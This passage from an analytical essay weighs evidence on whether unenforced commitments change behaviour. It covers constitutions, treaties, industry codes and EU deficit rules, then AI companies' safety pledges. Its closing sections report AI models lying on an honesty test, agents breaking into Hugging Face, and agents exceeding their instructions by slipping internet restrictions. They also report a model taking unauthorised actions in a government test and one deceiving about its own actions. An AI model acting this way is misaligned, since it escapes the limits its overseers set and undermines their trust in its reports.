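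Silence is weak evidence of acceptance when objecting is difficult. Breyer admitted that the Senate can't easily object as a body to everything that most senators oppose. A vote to pay the appointee is better evidence, because senators had to take a position on a particular case. The evidence of acceptance is weak for the Illinois practice, since both houses gain from skipping readings and the minority legislators who lose from it keep going to court.

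### Pledges their authors can rewrite

Constitutions are hard to amend, which partly excuses letting practice change them. Companies don't have this excuse because they can rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they like, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A company whose practice has drifted from its text can change the text and explain why. If it leaves the old wording on its website, it is still inviting people to believe that wording.

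It is also hard to find anyone who has accepted the company's breaches. Senators knew about recess appointments because they could see the appointees at work. Outsiders rarely know which tests an AI company skipped, and they can't accept a breach they don't know about. The same problem applies to any private practice, including the Reagan administration's secret rules for testing missile defences.

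Practice can still help show what vague promises require. Many companies have promised red-teaming without saying how many experts will do it or for how long. If developers publish what they do, and governments and independent researchers treat it as adequate, a company that does the same is probably keeping its promise. The Seoul pledge to withhold a model leaves much less to interpret, apart from the threshold.

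No single company can rewrite the Seoul commitments or the White House accord, so these look more like constitutions or treaties. International lawyers use the later practice of a treaty's parties to interpret it, if that practice shows that the parties agree on what it means. This is reasonable when the same states owe the duties and benefit from them. If AI companies all settled on a lax reading of their safety pledges, they would also agree on the meaning, but they made those pledges largely to benefit other people.

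A company would have a weak case if it instead borrowed the drug makers' argument and said that years of silence from the Federal Trade Commission had misled it. The oldest of the White House pledges dates only from 2023, long after the commission's first cases over privacy promises. The drug makers were also surprised by an agency's new reading of an ambiguous regulation, and a company can hardly claim similar surprise at the meaning of a clear promise it wrote itself.

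## Whether unenforced commitments change behaviour

As Downs and his co-authors argued about treaties, good compliance doesn't prove that a promise changed anything.

Suppose ten governments promise not to censor newspapers, and eight keep the promise. If eight in ten similar governments that promised nothing also left newspapers alone, the promise probably changed nothing. If only five in ten did, the promise may have mattered, unless the governments that made it were already more tolerant. Researchers call this problem selection, and it can bias the comparison in either direction. Governments that already have a free press can easily promise one, which makes promises look effective. But promises can look useless or even harmful if governments make them to quiet critics just after jailing several editors.

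An experimenter can avoid selection bias by randomly assigning who has to follow a rule. Nobody can assign constitutions, treaties or AI pledges at random, so researchers have to look for comparisons that are nearly as good.

### Rights on paper and in practice

For their 2013 study of sham constitutions, Law and Versteeg recorded which of 15 rights appeared in each of 729 constitutions from 188 countries (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023, *The comparative constitutional compliance database*). They then scored how far governments respected those rights, mostly using a dataset that covers 1981 to 2010. A country's score is the share of its promises that it keeps. A country that promises ten rights, fully respects four and half respects two would score 5 out of 10.

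In Law's summary for I-CONnect, Sudan had the worst sham constitution and Zimbabwe the second worst. China's was among the 25 worst in 1986. By 2006, according to *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China* (Albert, 2013), it had moved to a list of the 25 weakest, which promise little and deliver little.

Law and Versteeg had to set their own thresholds for the literacy rate that shows a government has kept a promise of education and the life expectancy that shows it has kept a promise of health care. Their score also doesn't measure what the promises achieved. A government that keeps half of them might have respected fewer rights without a constitution, or the same ones.

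In 2021, the economist Stefan Voigt surveyed research on the gap between constitutional text and reality. He then helped build a larger measure of that gap, the Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database, which covers 14 rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt took the promises from a single collection of constitutional texts and the evidence of practice from a single set of expert ratings, so that scores for different rights would be comparable. The experts usually rate a government on a five-point scale, and either of the top two ratings counts as compliance.

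Compliance rose over the period, mostly around the end of the Cold War. It is closely related to democracy but only loosely to income, so poor countries can and do keep constitutional promises.

Gutmann and colleagues also compared each country with itself over time to see whether particular clauses go with better compliance. When a constitution allowed the dismissal of a head of state or government for violating it, compliance was higher by nearly half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). When it required officials to swear an oath to uphold it, any increase in compliance could have been due to chance. National constitutions therefore give little sign that such oaths improve compliance, although appellate judges in Illinois worried that the enrolled bill doctrine diminished the legislators' oath.

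Democracy, rather than the threat of dismissal, could account for leaders' improved compliance with the constitution, because countries may add a dismissal clause at the same time as they become more democratic. Gutmann and colleagues suggest that others re-examine the result with a better method of separating cause from coincidence.

### Do new constitutions help?

Researchers' conclusions on this question seem to conflict. Metelska-Szaniawska, Gutmann and Voigt studied constitutional changes in 175 countries since 1900 in *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?* They found that compliance improved after countries adopted new constitutions, even though these tend to constrain governments more. Amendments had no significant effect.

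*The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, by Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It compares 96 new constitutions and finds that the quarter with the most rights led to worse government conduct than the rest, by about a third of a standard deviation on an index of respect for human rights. A long list gives governments excuses for neglecting rights and lets them violate one right in the name of another. In Russia, whose 1993 constitution has one of the longer lists, Vladimir Putin's government used religious freedom, human dignity and the protection of children to justify restrictions on free speech.

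Both findings could be true, since new constitutions may help on average while the longest ones help least. But some of the improvement after new constitutions could come from the way researchers score compliance. In the compliance database's main score, a kept promise counts as 1, a broken promise as 0, and a rule that the constitution doesn't contain as 0.5. If a government that already lets people travel freely writes that freedom into a new constitution, its score on that rule rises from 0.5 to 1, even though people are no freer than before.

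Chilton and Versteeg's index measures only conduct, so it doesn't have this problem, but selection may affect it more. Countries often write long lists of rights after a dictatorship or a civil war, when further abuses are likely whatever the constitution contains. Summary, Judgment's *Three trends in constitutional rights protection* adds that young countries with many rights are unlikely to catch up with old democracies that have few, even if the rights do some good. Chilton and Versteeg concede they can't prove that long lists cause worse conduct, because they know of no large group of countries that acquired extra rights for reasons unrelated to their politics.

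They also surveyed more than 4,000 people in Chile shortly before a 2022 referendum on a draft constitution with one of the world's longest lists of rights. Most respondents planned to vote against it, but still thought that more rights were better and saw no trade-off between the number of rights and how well a government would protect them. Drafters therefore please people by adding a right, whether or not it has any effect.

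### What independent courts add

Many constitutional lawyers would expect a right to work if an independent judge can enforce it. Chilton and Versteeg tested this for nine rights in *Courts’ Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights*. They counted a country as having an independent constitutional court if its judges could strike down laws and a widely used dataset rated them as fully independent.

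They estimated how likely each country was to have a given right, based on the other rights in its constitution. They then matched countries that had the right with similar countries that didn't, and checked whether those with the right had better conduct. Finally, they tested whether an independent court made that difference larger.

| Right in the constitution | Conduct where no independent court exists, compared with similar countries without the right | Added effect of an independent court |
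|---|---|---|
| Joining a union, forming a party, practising a religion | Better | None detected |
| Freedom from torture | Slightly worse, on weak evidence | None detected |
| Free expression, gender equality | No clear difference | None detected |
| Free movement | No clear difference | Negative, probably because of a few unusual countries |
| Education, health care | No clear difference in spending | None detected |

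Chilton and Versteeg found no consistent evidence that countries with independent courts are better at keeping the promises in their constitutions, although these countries respect rights more overall.

For some rights, their test had little chance of finding an effect. About 97 per cent of constitutions promise free expression, which leaves few countries for comparison. The matched sample for that right had only 204 observations, each covering one country in one year, compared with 1,426 for the right to join a union. In some alternative versions of the analysis, courts did seem to help with religion, torture and speech, but those results disappeared when the method changed slightly.

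Chilton and Versteeg offer four explanations for why courts might achieve so little. One is that governments retaliate. Hungary's constitutional court struck down about a third of the laws it reviewed between 1990 and 1995. After the Fidesz party won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, it enlarged the court, filled it with supporters and removed many fiscal matters from its jurisdiction. In Poland in 2015, a new government refused to publish rulings that went against it.

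Judges who know this may avoid confrontations. Russia's constitutional court gave religious groups one of their biggest victories by interpreting a registration law so that its most harmful part didn't apply to them, without declaring it unconstitutional. The Illinois Supreme Court, which habitually scolds the legislature but upholds its laws, may be showing a milder form of the same caution.

Judges also tend to rule as the majority would like, partly because elected politicians appoint them and can overturn rulings they oppose. When India's Supreme Court struck down land reforms in the 1960s and 1970s, parliament kept amending the constitution until the court gave way.

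Finally, courts can do little about some breaches. Torture by police is usually already illegal, so judges have no statute to strike down, and it happens in secret, so victims often have no evidence to support their claims. Promises of health care and education depend on budgets, which judges are reluctant to set. As in torture cases, outsiders often lack evidence of what happens while an AI company trains a model.

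### Rights with an organisation behind them

The rights to join a union, form a party and practise a religion stand out because they were associated with better government conduct even where no independent court could enforce them. Chilton and Versteeg noticed this pattern in a 2016 article and developed it into a book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). People exercise these rights through organisations that already have members, money and leaders, and that stand to lose a great deal if the government takes the right away. A union can call a strike when the government arrests its officials, whereas a columnist censored by the government has to find allies first.

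An existing organisation solves much of the coordination problem in Weingast's model, where each group fears resisting alone. A church, for example, knows its members will notice a ban on services.

Chilton and Versteeg supported the idea with case studies of unions in Tunisia, parties in Myanmar and religious groups in Russia. Besides going to court, the Russian groups lobbied friendly legislators, circulated petitions and ran education campaigns. Court rulings may also need this kind of support. South Africa's government never fully carried out a Constitutional Court ruling on housing, but it did carry out one on HIV drugs, where a campaign group kept up the pressure.

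Selection could still explain part of the pattern. A country may have written the right to strike into its constitution because its unions were already strong, and those unions might have protected strikers even without the constitutional right. Chilton and Versteeg control for the strength of civil society in general, which partly answers this objection, but they don't control separately for the strength of unions or churches.

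### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties usually have a committee to read governments' reports, but no one to punish a government that ignores the committee. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They measured repression, such as political imprisonment, torture and killings, on a five-point scale, and compared it with how many of the main United Nations human rights treaties each government had ratified.

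Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found no sign that governments that had ratified more human rights treaties repressed people less, and some signs that they repressed them more. They concluded that many governments ratify for show, and used the sociological idea of decoupling to explain how they can. But they also found less repression in countries with more links to international non-governmental organisations. Activists could use the treaties' standards to put pressure on a government, whether or not it had ratified them sincerely.

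Selection is a serious problem here, since a government that foreigners are criticising for torture has more reason to ratify than one that nobody is watching. The measure of repression may also overstate abuses in later years. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter, so conduct they would have overlooked in 1980 counted against a government twenty years later. Because ratifications also accumulated over those years, treaties would seem to be associated with worse conduct even if governments had not changed how they behaved. When Fariss corrected for the stricter standards, governments that had ratified the convention against torture had better records.

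The claim that treaties make governments worse is therefore doubtful. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's finding about activists has held up better, and it is consistent with what Chilton and Versteeg found about organisations. The political scientist Beth Simmons reached a similar conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argues that treaties have the most effect in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because people there have something to gain from demanding their rights and some chance of succeeding.

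### Chemical plants and climate targets

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. At first the association had no outside inspectors and didn't expel members that ignored the code.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They had unusually good data because federal law requires American plants to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. They used reports from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

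Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association were dirtier than other chemical firms before it adopted the Responsible Care code, and they improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox thought that, without sanctions, the code had attracted firms that wanted a reputation for responsibility without doing the work. Some members may have made real improvements, but others could share the credit for them.

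Membership wasn't random, so members may have improved slowly because their plants were harder to clean up. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study covering the years up to 2001. They still found that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants outside the scheme, after allowing for toxicity. Selection is therefore a less plausible explanation for Responsible Care's poor results than for those of most other commitments discussed here.

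Corporate climate targets seem to have done better, although outsiders can't tell whether many of them were met. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies with targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. About 60 per cent met their targets, 9 per cent missed them, and the remaining 31 per cent stopped reporting on them.

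The success rate depends heavily on how one counts the companies that went silent. Among companies that reported a result, nearly nine in ten succeeded. If all the silent companies failed, then four in ten of all the companies failed. Companies about to miss a target have an obvious reason to go silent, so the true success rate is probably closer to the pessimistic estimate.

Even the companies that met their emissions targets may not have done anything unusual. They set the targets themselves, and many could have chosen easy ones. The pandemic also cut emissions in 2020, whether or not companies had made pledges.

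Jiang, Kim and Lu's evidence on incentives is more informative. Companies got better press coverage and higher environmental ratings when they announced targets, but suffered no detectable fall in share price, ratings or press coverage when they missed them. This is close to what we would expect if promises last because they carry little risk for those who make them. It also suggests that the companies that met their targets weren't driven by fear of embarrassment.

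### Promises in the laboratory

Economists can create commitments in a laboratory and decide at random who is subject to them. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld did so in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006). Volunteers in groups of three each received 20 points, which they could keep or put into a common fund. Each point in the fund gave every member of the group half a point. If all three contributed everything, each ended up with 30 points. But players got back only half of each point they contributed, so each did better by keeping their points and sharing in what the others gave.

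Tyran and Feld then introduced a rule that everyone must contribute all 20 points. In some groups, anyone who broke it was fined 14 points, more than the 10 they gained by keeping everything. In others the fine was only 4, so a selfish player would still break the rule and gain 6 points.

The heavy fine produced almost complete compliance. The light fine had little effect when the experimenters imposed it, but groups that had voted for it themselves contributed much more. The vote seems to have worked by changing what players expected of one another. Players who expected the others to comply tended to comply too, as the coordination view predicts.

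Selection can still bias such an experiment, because a group that votes for a rule may contain more cooperative people. In a 2010 study, Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman addressed this by having a computer decide at random whether to count a group's votes or impose a result. They could then compare people who had voted the same way and were playing under the same rule, which some groups had chosen by vote and others had been given by the computer. People cooperated more when their group had chosen the rule, so choosing a rule seems to have an effect of its own.

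In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), the economist Christoph Vanberg studied promises that people could break without being fined. Pairs of strangers exchanged messages, and many promised to be generous. A computer then chose one person in each pair to divide some money. That person could take 14 and leave the partner with nothing, or take 10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of 12.

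Before the decision, Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new partner. The decider could see what someone else had promised the new partner, but the new partner didn't know about the switch. A new partner who had received a promise would therefore expect generosity as much as the old one did. If deciders kept promises only to avoid disappointing people, the switch should have made no difference.

Nearly three-quarters of the deciders who had made a promise were generous to the person they had promised. When deciders were switched to a new partner, only a little over half were generous, even if somebody else had made that partner the same promise. People apparently care about keeping their own word, independently of how the other person will feel.

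This is good evidence that a bare promise can change behaviour, because chance determined who switched. But about a quarter still broke their word in the laboratory, and it is harder to know how far the result applies to a government or company. Vanberg's volunteers gave up 4 units of a small sum and had made the promise themselves a few minutes earlier. At an AI company, the person who signed the pledge may have left by the time a model is ready, and the people who decide whether to release it may feel that someone else made the promise.

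### What the scores of AI companies show

Wang and colleagues used their 30 indicators for the 2023 White House commitments to score 16 companies. A company got one point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Most of the disagreements came from the commitments' vague wording and from differences in how much detail the companies published.

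OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 4 points. The average was 52 per cent in the published version of the study, a point lower than in the earlier version.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average score was 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, but each met only two of the three indicators.

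A company that scored zero may still guard its weights well and publish nothing about how, since the details could help a thief. Some of the signatories also do little or no model development, so the promise hardly applied to them.

High scores can mislead as well. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, but several made no models that produce either. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against the same goal.

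Even a perfect record of what the companies did would not show whether the pledges changed their behaviour. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed, nor did they score similar companies that never signed. The automated part of their search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so it could include work from before the first pledges that July. OpenAI, for instance, had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March.

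The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. Two extra months can hardly explain so large a difference, so it is weak evidence that signing works. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better to begin with. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, came from that group, and they had the six highest scores.

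To estimate the effect of the pledges, a researcher would need scores from before and after for both signatories and similar companies that didn't sign. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the signatories rose from 40 to 69 and the others from 35 to 58. The signatories gained 29 points, but the others gained 23 without signing, perhaps because customers and regulators had begun to ask about safety. The pledge could therefore account for about 6 of those 29 points. The signatories might have gained even those 6 without the pledge, if they signed because they already planned to do more.

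A comparison group would be hard to find because nearly every large American developer signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies instead report on their progress six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they would not have done without it. That would be an improvement, though companies have an incentive to credit their pledges with work they were going to do anyway.

### Commitments that can work without sanctions

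An unenforced commitment seems most likely to change what a government does when it gives an existing organisation something to defend. Studies of both constitutions and treaties, using several methods, support this, though strong organisations may also be why some of those commitments exist. Experiments, which are much less open to that doubt, show that people will follow a rule against their own interest if they helped to choose it and expect others to follow it, and that many will keep a promise they made in person. Nobody has shown that this holds when a large company makes the promise and billions of dollars are at stake.

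There is little good evidence that broad promises to the public change behaviour when no one checks them and no group's interests depend on them. Responsible Care was such a promise, and its record looked no better after an attempt to correct for selection. Selection could explain much of the apparent harm from human rights treaties and long lists of constitutional rights, and it could equally explain the apparent success of dismissal clauses, climate targets and the AI companies with the highest scores.

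Most of the AI pledges are also promises to the public. The people who would suffer from a stolen model or a biological weapon can't organise in advance, because they don't know they would be the victims. Independent security researchers are an exception, because they gain directly from the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. But they have nothing like a union's power to strike, and half of the 16 companies scored zero on that promise too.

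## Whether tolerated breach weakens a commitment

Breaking a commitment does little to weaken it if it never changed anyone's behaviour, but researchers disagree about what happens when people breach one that once had some influence. Some think, like David Strauss, that open defiance makes a text a weaker focal point. They expect each tolerated breach to encourage the next, until the people bound by the text cut it back to match what they do. Others expect the text to outlast the breaches and keep some influence, because critics can still quote it and those who break it still have to explain themselves.

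A body can breach or revise an inconvenient commitment, or keep the wording and reinterpret it so that its conduct complies.

### Litter, graffiti and a five-euro note

*The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), by Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg, reports six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen that tested whether breach spreads. In one, the researchers hung a flyer on each bicycle parked in an alley, near a sign that forbade graffiti. There was no bin, so cyclists had to take the flyer with them or drop it. When the walls were clean, 33 per cent of cyclists littered, compared with 69 per cent after the researchers had covered the walls in graffiti.

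| Rule that others had visibly broken | What the researchers measured | When the place was in order | When it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graffiti | Dropping a flyer | 33% | 69% |
| No locking bicycles to a fence | Squeezing through a forbidden gap in the fence | 27% | 82% |
| Return shopping trolleys | Dropping a flyer | 30% | 58% |
| No fireworks before New Year | Dropping a flyer | 52% | 80% |
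| No graffiti or no littering | Stealing an envelope with a visible €5 note | 13% | 27% with graffiti, 25% with litter |

In every version, people broke a different rule from the one that others had broken. Keizer and his colleagues concluded that signs of others disregarding a rule weaken people's general wish to behave properly, so people act more often for convenience or money. If they are right, a legislature that openly skips readings might grow careless about its other rules too.

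Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker criticised these methods in 2014. The observers knew which version they were recording, which could have biased their records. Passers-by may also have copied one another, in which case they should not be counted as independent observations. Marc Keuschnigg and Tobias Wolbring nevertheless found the same basic effect in three German field experiments, published in 2015. But when they varied how much people could gain by breaking a rule, disorder increased rule-breaking only when the gain was small.

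Skipping the reading of a bill is fairly similar to dropping a flyer, since both save a little trouble and seem to hurt nobody. Delaying an AI model could cost a company billions of dollars, so Keizer's results provide little evidence about whether one company's breach will lead another to release a dangerous model.

### Europe's deficit and debt limits

The European Union's limits on government borrowing have a much longer record. Since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, member states have had to keep their annual deficits within 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and their debts within 60 per cent, or at least falling towards that level. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added detail on enforcement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes action against a government with an excessive deficit, and the member states' finance ministers decide whether to take it. A eurozone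 country that keeps ignoring their demands can be fined.

In November 2003 the Commission asked the ministers to move France and Germany one step closer to sanctions. The proposals did not win enough votes, and the ministers instead adopted their own conclusions, which suspended the procedure while the two governments promised to do better. The Commission sued. In July 2004, in Case C-27/04, the Court of Justice held that it could not annul a failure to reach a majority, but it annulled the conclusions because the ministers had no power to replace the treaty's procedure with their own. The ruling did not lead to sanctions, and in 2005 the governments rewrote the pact to allow more excuses and longer deadlines.

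Up to this point, events had followed the pessimists' prediction. Two powerful countries breached the rule, the other governments tolerated it, and together they then weakened the text. But France and Germany soon brought their deficits back below 3 per cent, and by mid-2008 no euro country was under the procedure. Strong economic growth explains much of this improvement. In 2011, after the financial crisis, 24 of the 27 member states were under the procedure, and the governments rewrote the rules again, this time making them stricter. A fine the Commission proposed would now take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted to stop it.

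The stricter version failed its first serious test in July 2016. The ministers found that neither Spain nor Portugal had done enough to reduce its deficit. Each could have been fined up to 0.2 per cent of GDP, about €2 billion for Spain, but the Commission recommended fines of zero and the ministers agreed. Earlier that year Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, had explained its leniency towards France with the words "because it is France". Yet Portugal's deficit fell below 3 per cent of GDP in 2016, and Spain's did by 2018.

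Martin Larch and Stefano Santacroce, using a database they built for the European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, found that governments complied with the EU's main fiscal rules in only a little over half of cases from 1998 to 2019. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, economists at the International Monetary Fund, used the behaviour of countries outside the EU to estimate what deficits EU countries would have run without the 3 per cent limit. They found that the limit increased the number of deficits close to 3 per cent and made both large deficits and large surpluses rarer.

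The debt limit of 60 per cent of GDP seems to have influenced governments much less than the deficit limit. In 2024 Italy's debt was about 135 per cent of GDP and France's about 113. A finance minister can bring a deficit under 3 per cent within a year or two, but getting Italy's debt down to 60 per cent would take decades, so no government can expect to get credit for it.

The EU suspended its fiscal rules during the pandemic and rewrote them again in 2024. Each government now agrees a path for its spending over four to seven years. The maximum fine fell to 0.05 per cent of GDP for each six months of inaction, partly because ministers might be more willing to impose a smaller one. In 2025 many governments also got permission to exceed their spending paths to pay for defence until 2028. At the start of 2026 at least nine countries, including France and Italy, were under the procedure for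 excessive deficits, for which no government had ever paid a fine. Spain and Austria had paid fines, but for misreporting their figures.

The limits of 3 and 60 per cent have not changed. The member states could replace them by a unanimous vote, but they have found it easier to keep rewriting the rules on what happens when a government exceeds them. Repeated breaches have weakened the threat of punishment, but the 3 per cent limit still influences budgets.

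### Three disputed model releases

AI companies' safety frameworks have existed only since 2023, and critics have compiled most of the record on them. Gallagher describes three cases from 2025 and 2026 and gives each company's response.

The clearest breach is xAI's. In August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline, it published a framework that barred it from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company answered that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts by itself, as coding agents do. The threshold as she describes it has no exception for coding models, so xAI seems to have reinterpreted the threshold to excuse a breach.

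xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. A result so close to the limit could mean that the threshold still had some influence after xAI had breached it, much as deficits cluster near 3 per cent. It could also be a coincidence, and one score isn't enough to tell.

Google's case is less clear. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new safety evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said that it had also carried out further evaluations, and that these confirmed the update was safe to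 launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with safety documentation for that model. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on it since the update, which would mean people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the old one. If Google ran the further evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate and failed only to be open about it.

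OpenAI's dispute is about what its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) means. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first OpenAI model rated High for cybersecurity, the lower of the framework's two danger levels. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before a model with that rating is used on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

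In its defence, OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear. The text partly supports OpenAI, because its description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, but its list of required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading is also very convenient for the company, which admits that it has no robust way to test for that kind of autonomy, so a model could have it without ever triggering the requirement.

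OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to accept this reading. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and top management can reject the recommendation.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also introduced regular public risk reports and nonbinding safety goals.

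Anthropic argued in the new text that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that the strongest security measures might be beyond any single company.

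Holden Karnofsky worried about the pressure to declare AI models free of dangerous capabilities, since finding one could force a ruinous slowdown. Greece's reporting under the EU deficit rules illustrates the risk. Its official deficit figure for 2009 was 3.7 per cent of GDP until October of that year, when a new government announced that the true figure would be about 12.5 per cent. In both cases, those bound by the rule also supplied the evidence about whether they were following it.

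Gallagher accepts part of Anthropic's case. She thinks the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and she wants standards that companies don't write for themselves. But she fears that if the most cautious company minimizes its commitments, the others will do the same.

The objection that competition was not new is harder for Anthropic to answer. It already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it applies when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Anthropic also had a narrower option, since earlier versions of its policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable safeguards.

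OpenAI has a similar clause that lets it relax its safeguards under four conditions. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has built or released such a model, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit the change, and stay more protective than the rival. If Anthropic had kept its pledge and added conditions like these, it could still have responded to a reckless competitor, but only by showing that one existed.

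In August 2026 Anthropic still maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links the pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

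Losing the pledge therefore didn't stop Anthropic from pausing, but it left outsiders without a stated condition for when the company should pause or resume. Adler told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Whether OpenAI paused because of its framework

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026, so it is the best place to look for a pledge that a company kept at real expense. The higher danger level in OpenAI's framework is Critical. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until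 it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for an unreleased model called Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and presented the decision as an application of the framework. Forlini also notes, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that the framework had committed the company to pausing.

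The Astra restrictions therefore followed from the framework, but they were not a complete halt, because work that met the new controls continued. OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to halt all work, since it had specified the controls by the time it announced the finding. A stricter reader would answer that a company can't satisfy a "Critical standard" it has never published. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached this level. It released Astra on 3 September without updating it, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still described the April 2025 version in late October.

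The other pauses had different causes.

| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason it gave | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Not clearly |
| From 7 August | Paused Astra work that didn't meet the new controls | Astra might be Critical | Yes, at least in part |
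| 25 September | Paused training of its most advanced models | Agents had gone beyond their instructions | It cited no threshold |
| 28 September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short on safety | Possibly, but it cited no threshold |

OpenAI's explanations do not clearly separate the first two rows. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. Forlini reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the two-week pause had come after the break-in and was meant to make training more secure.

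The timing also suggests that the break-in was the main cause. Axios reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was already slowing its research to improve security. OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the night of 6 August.

The September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The company's blog, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), gave a more specific trigger, saying that an agent in training had reached a public chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

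Three days later OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was more deceptive about its own actions. The framework forbids releasing a model at a danger level without adequate safeguards against misalignment, so it may have required this decision, though Jain's public explanation did not rely on it.

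OpenAI said that these pauses had delayed its research, and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work. The company was plainly willing to give something up for safety, but the framework accounts for only part of that.
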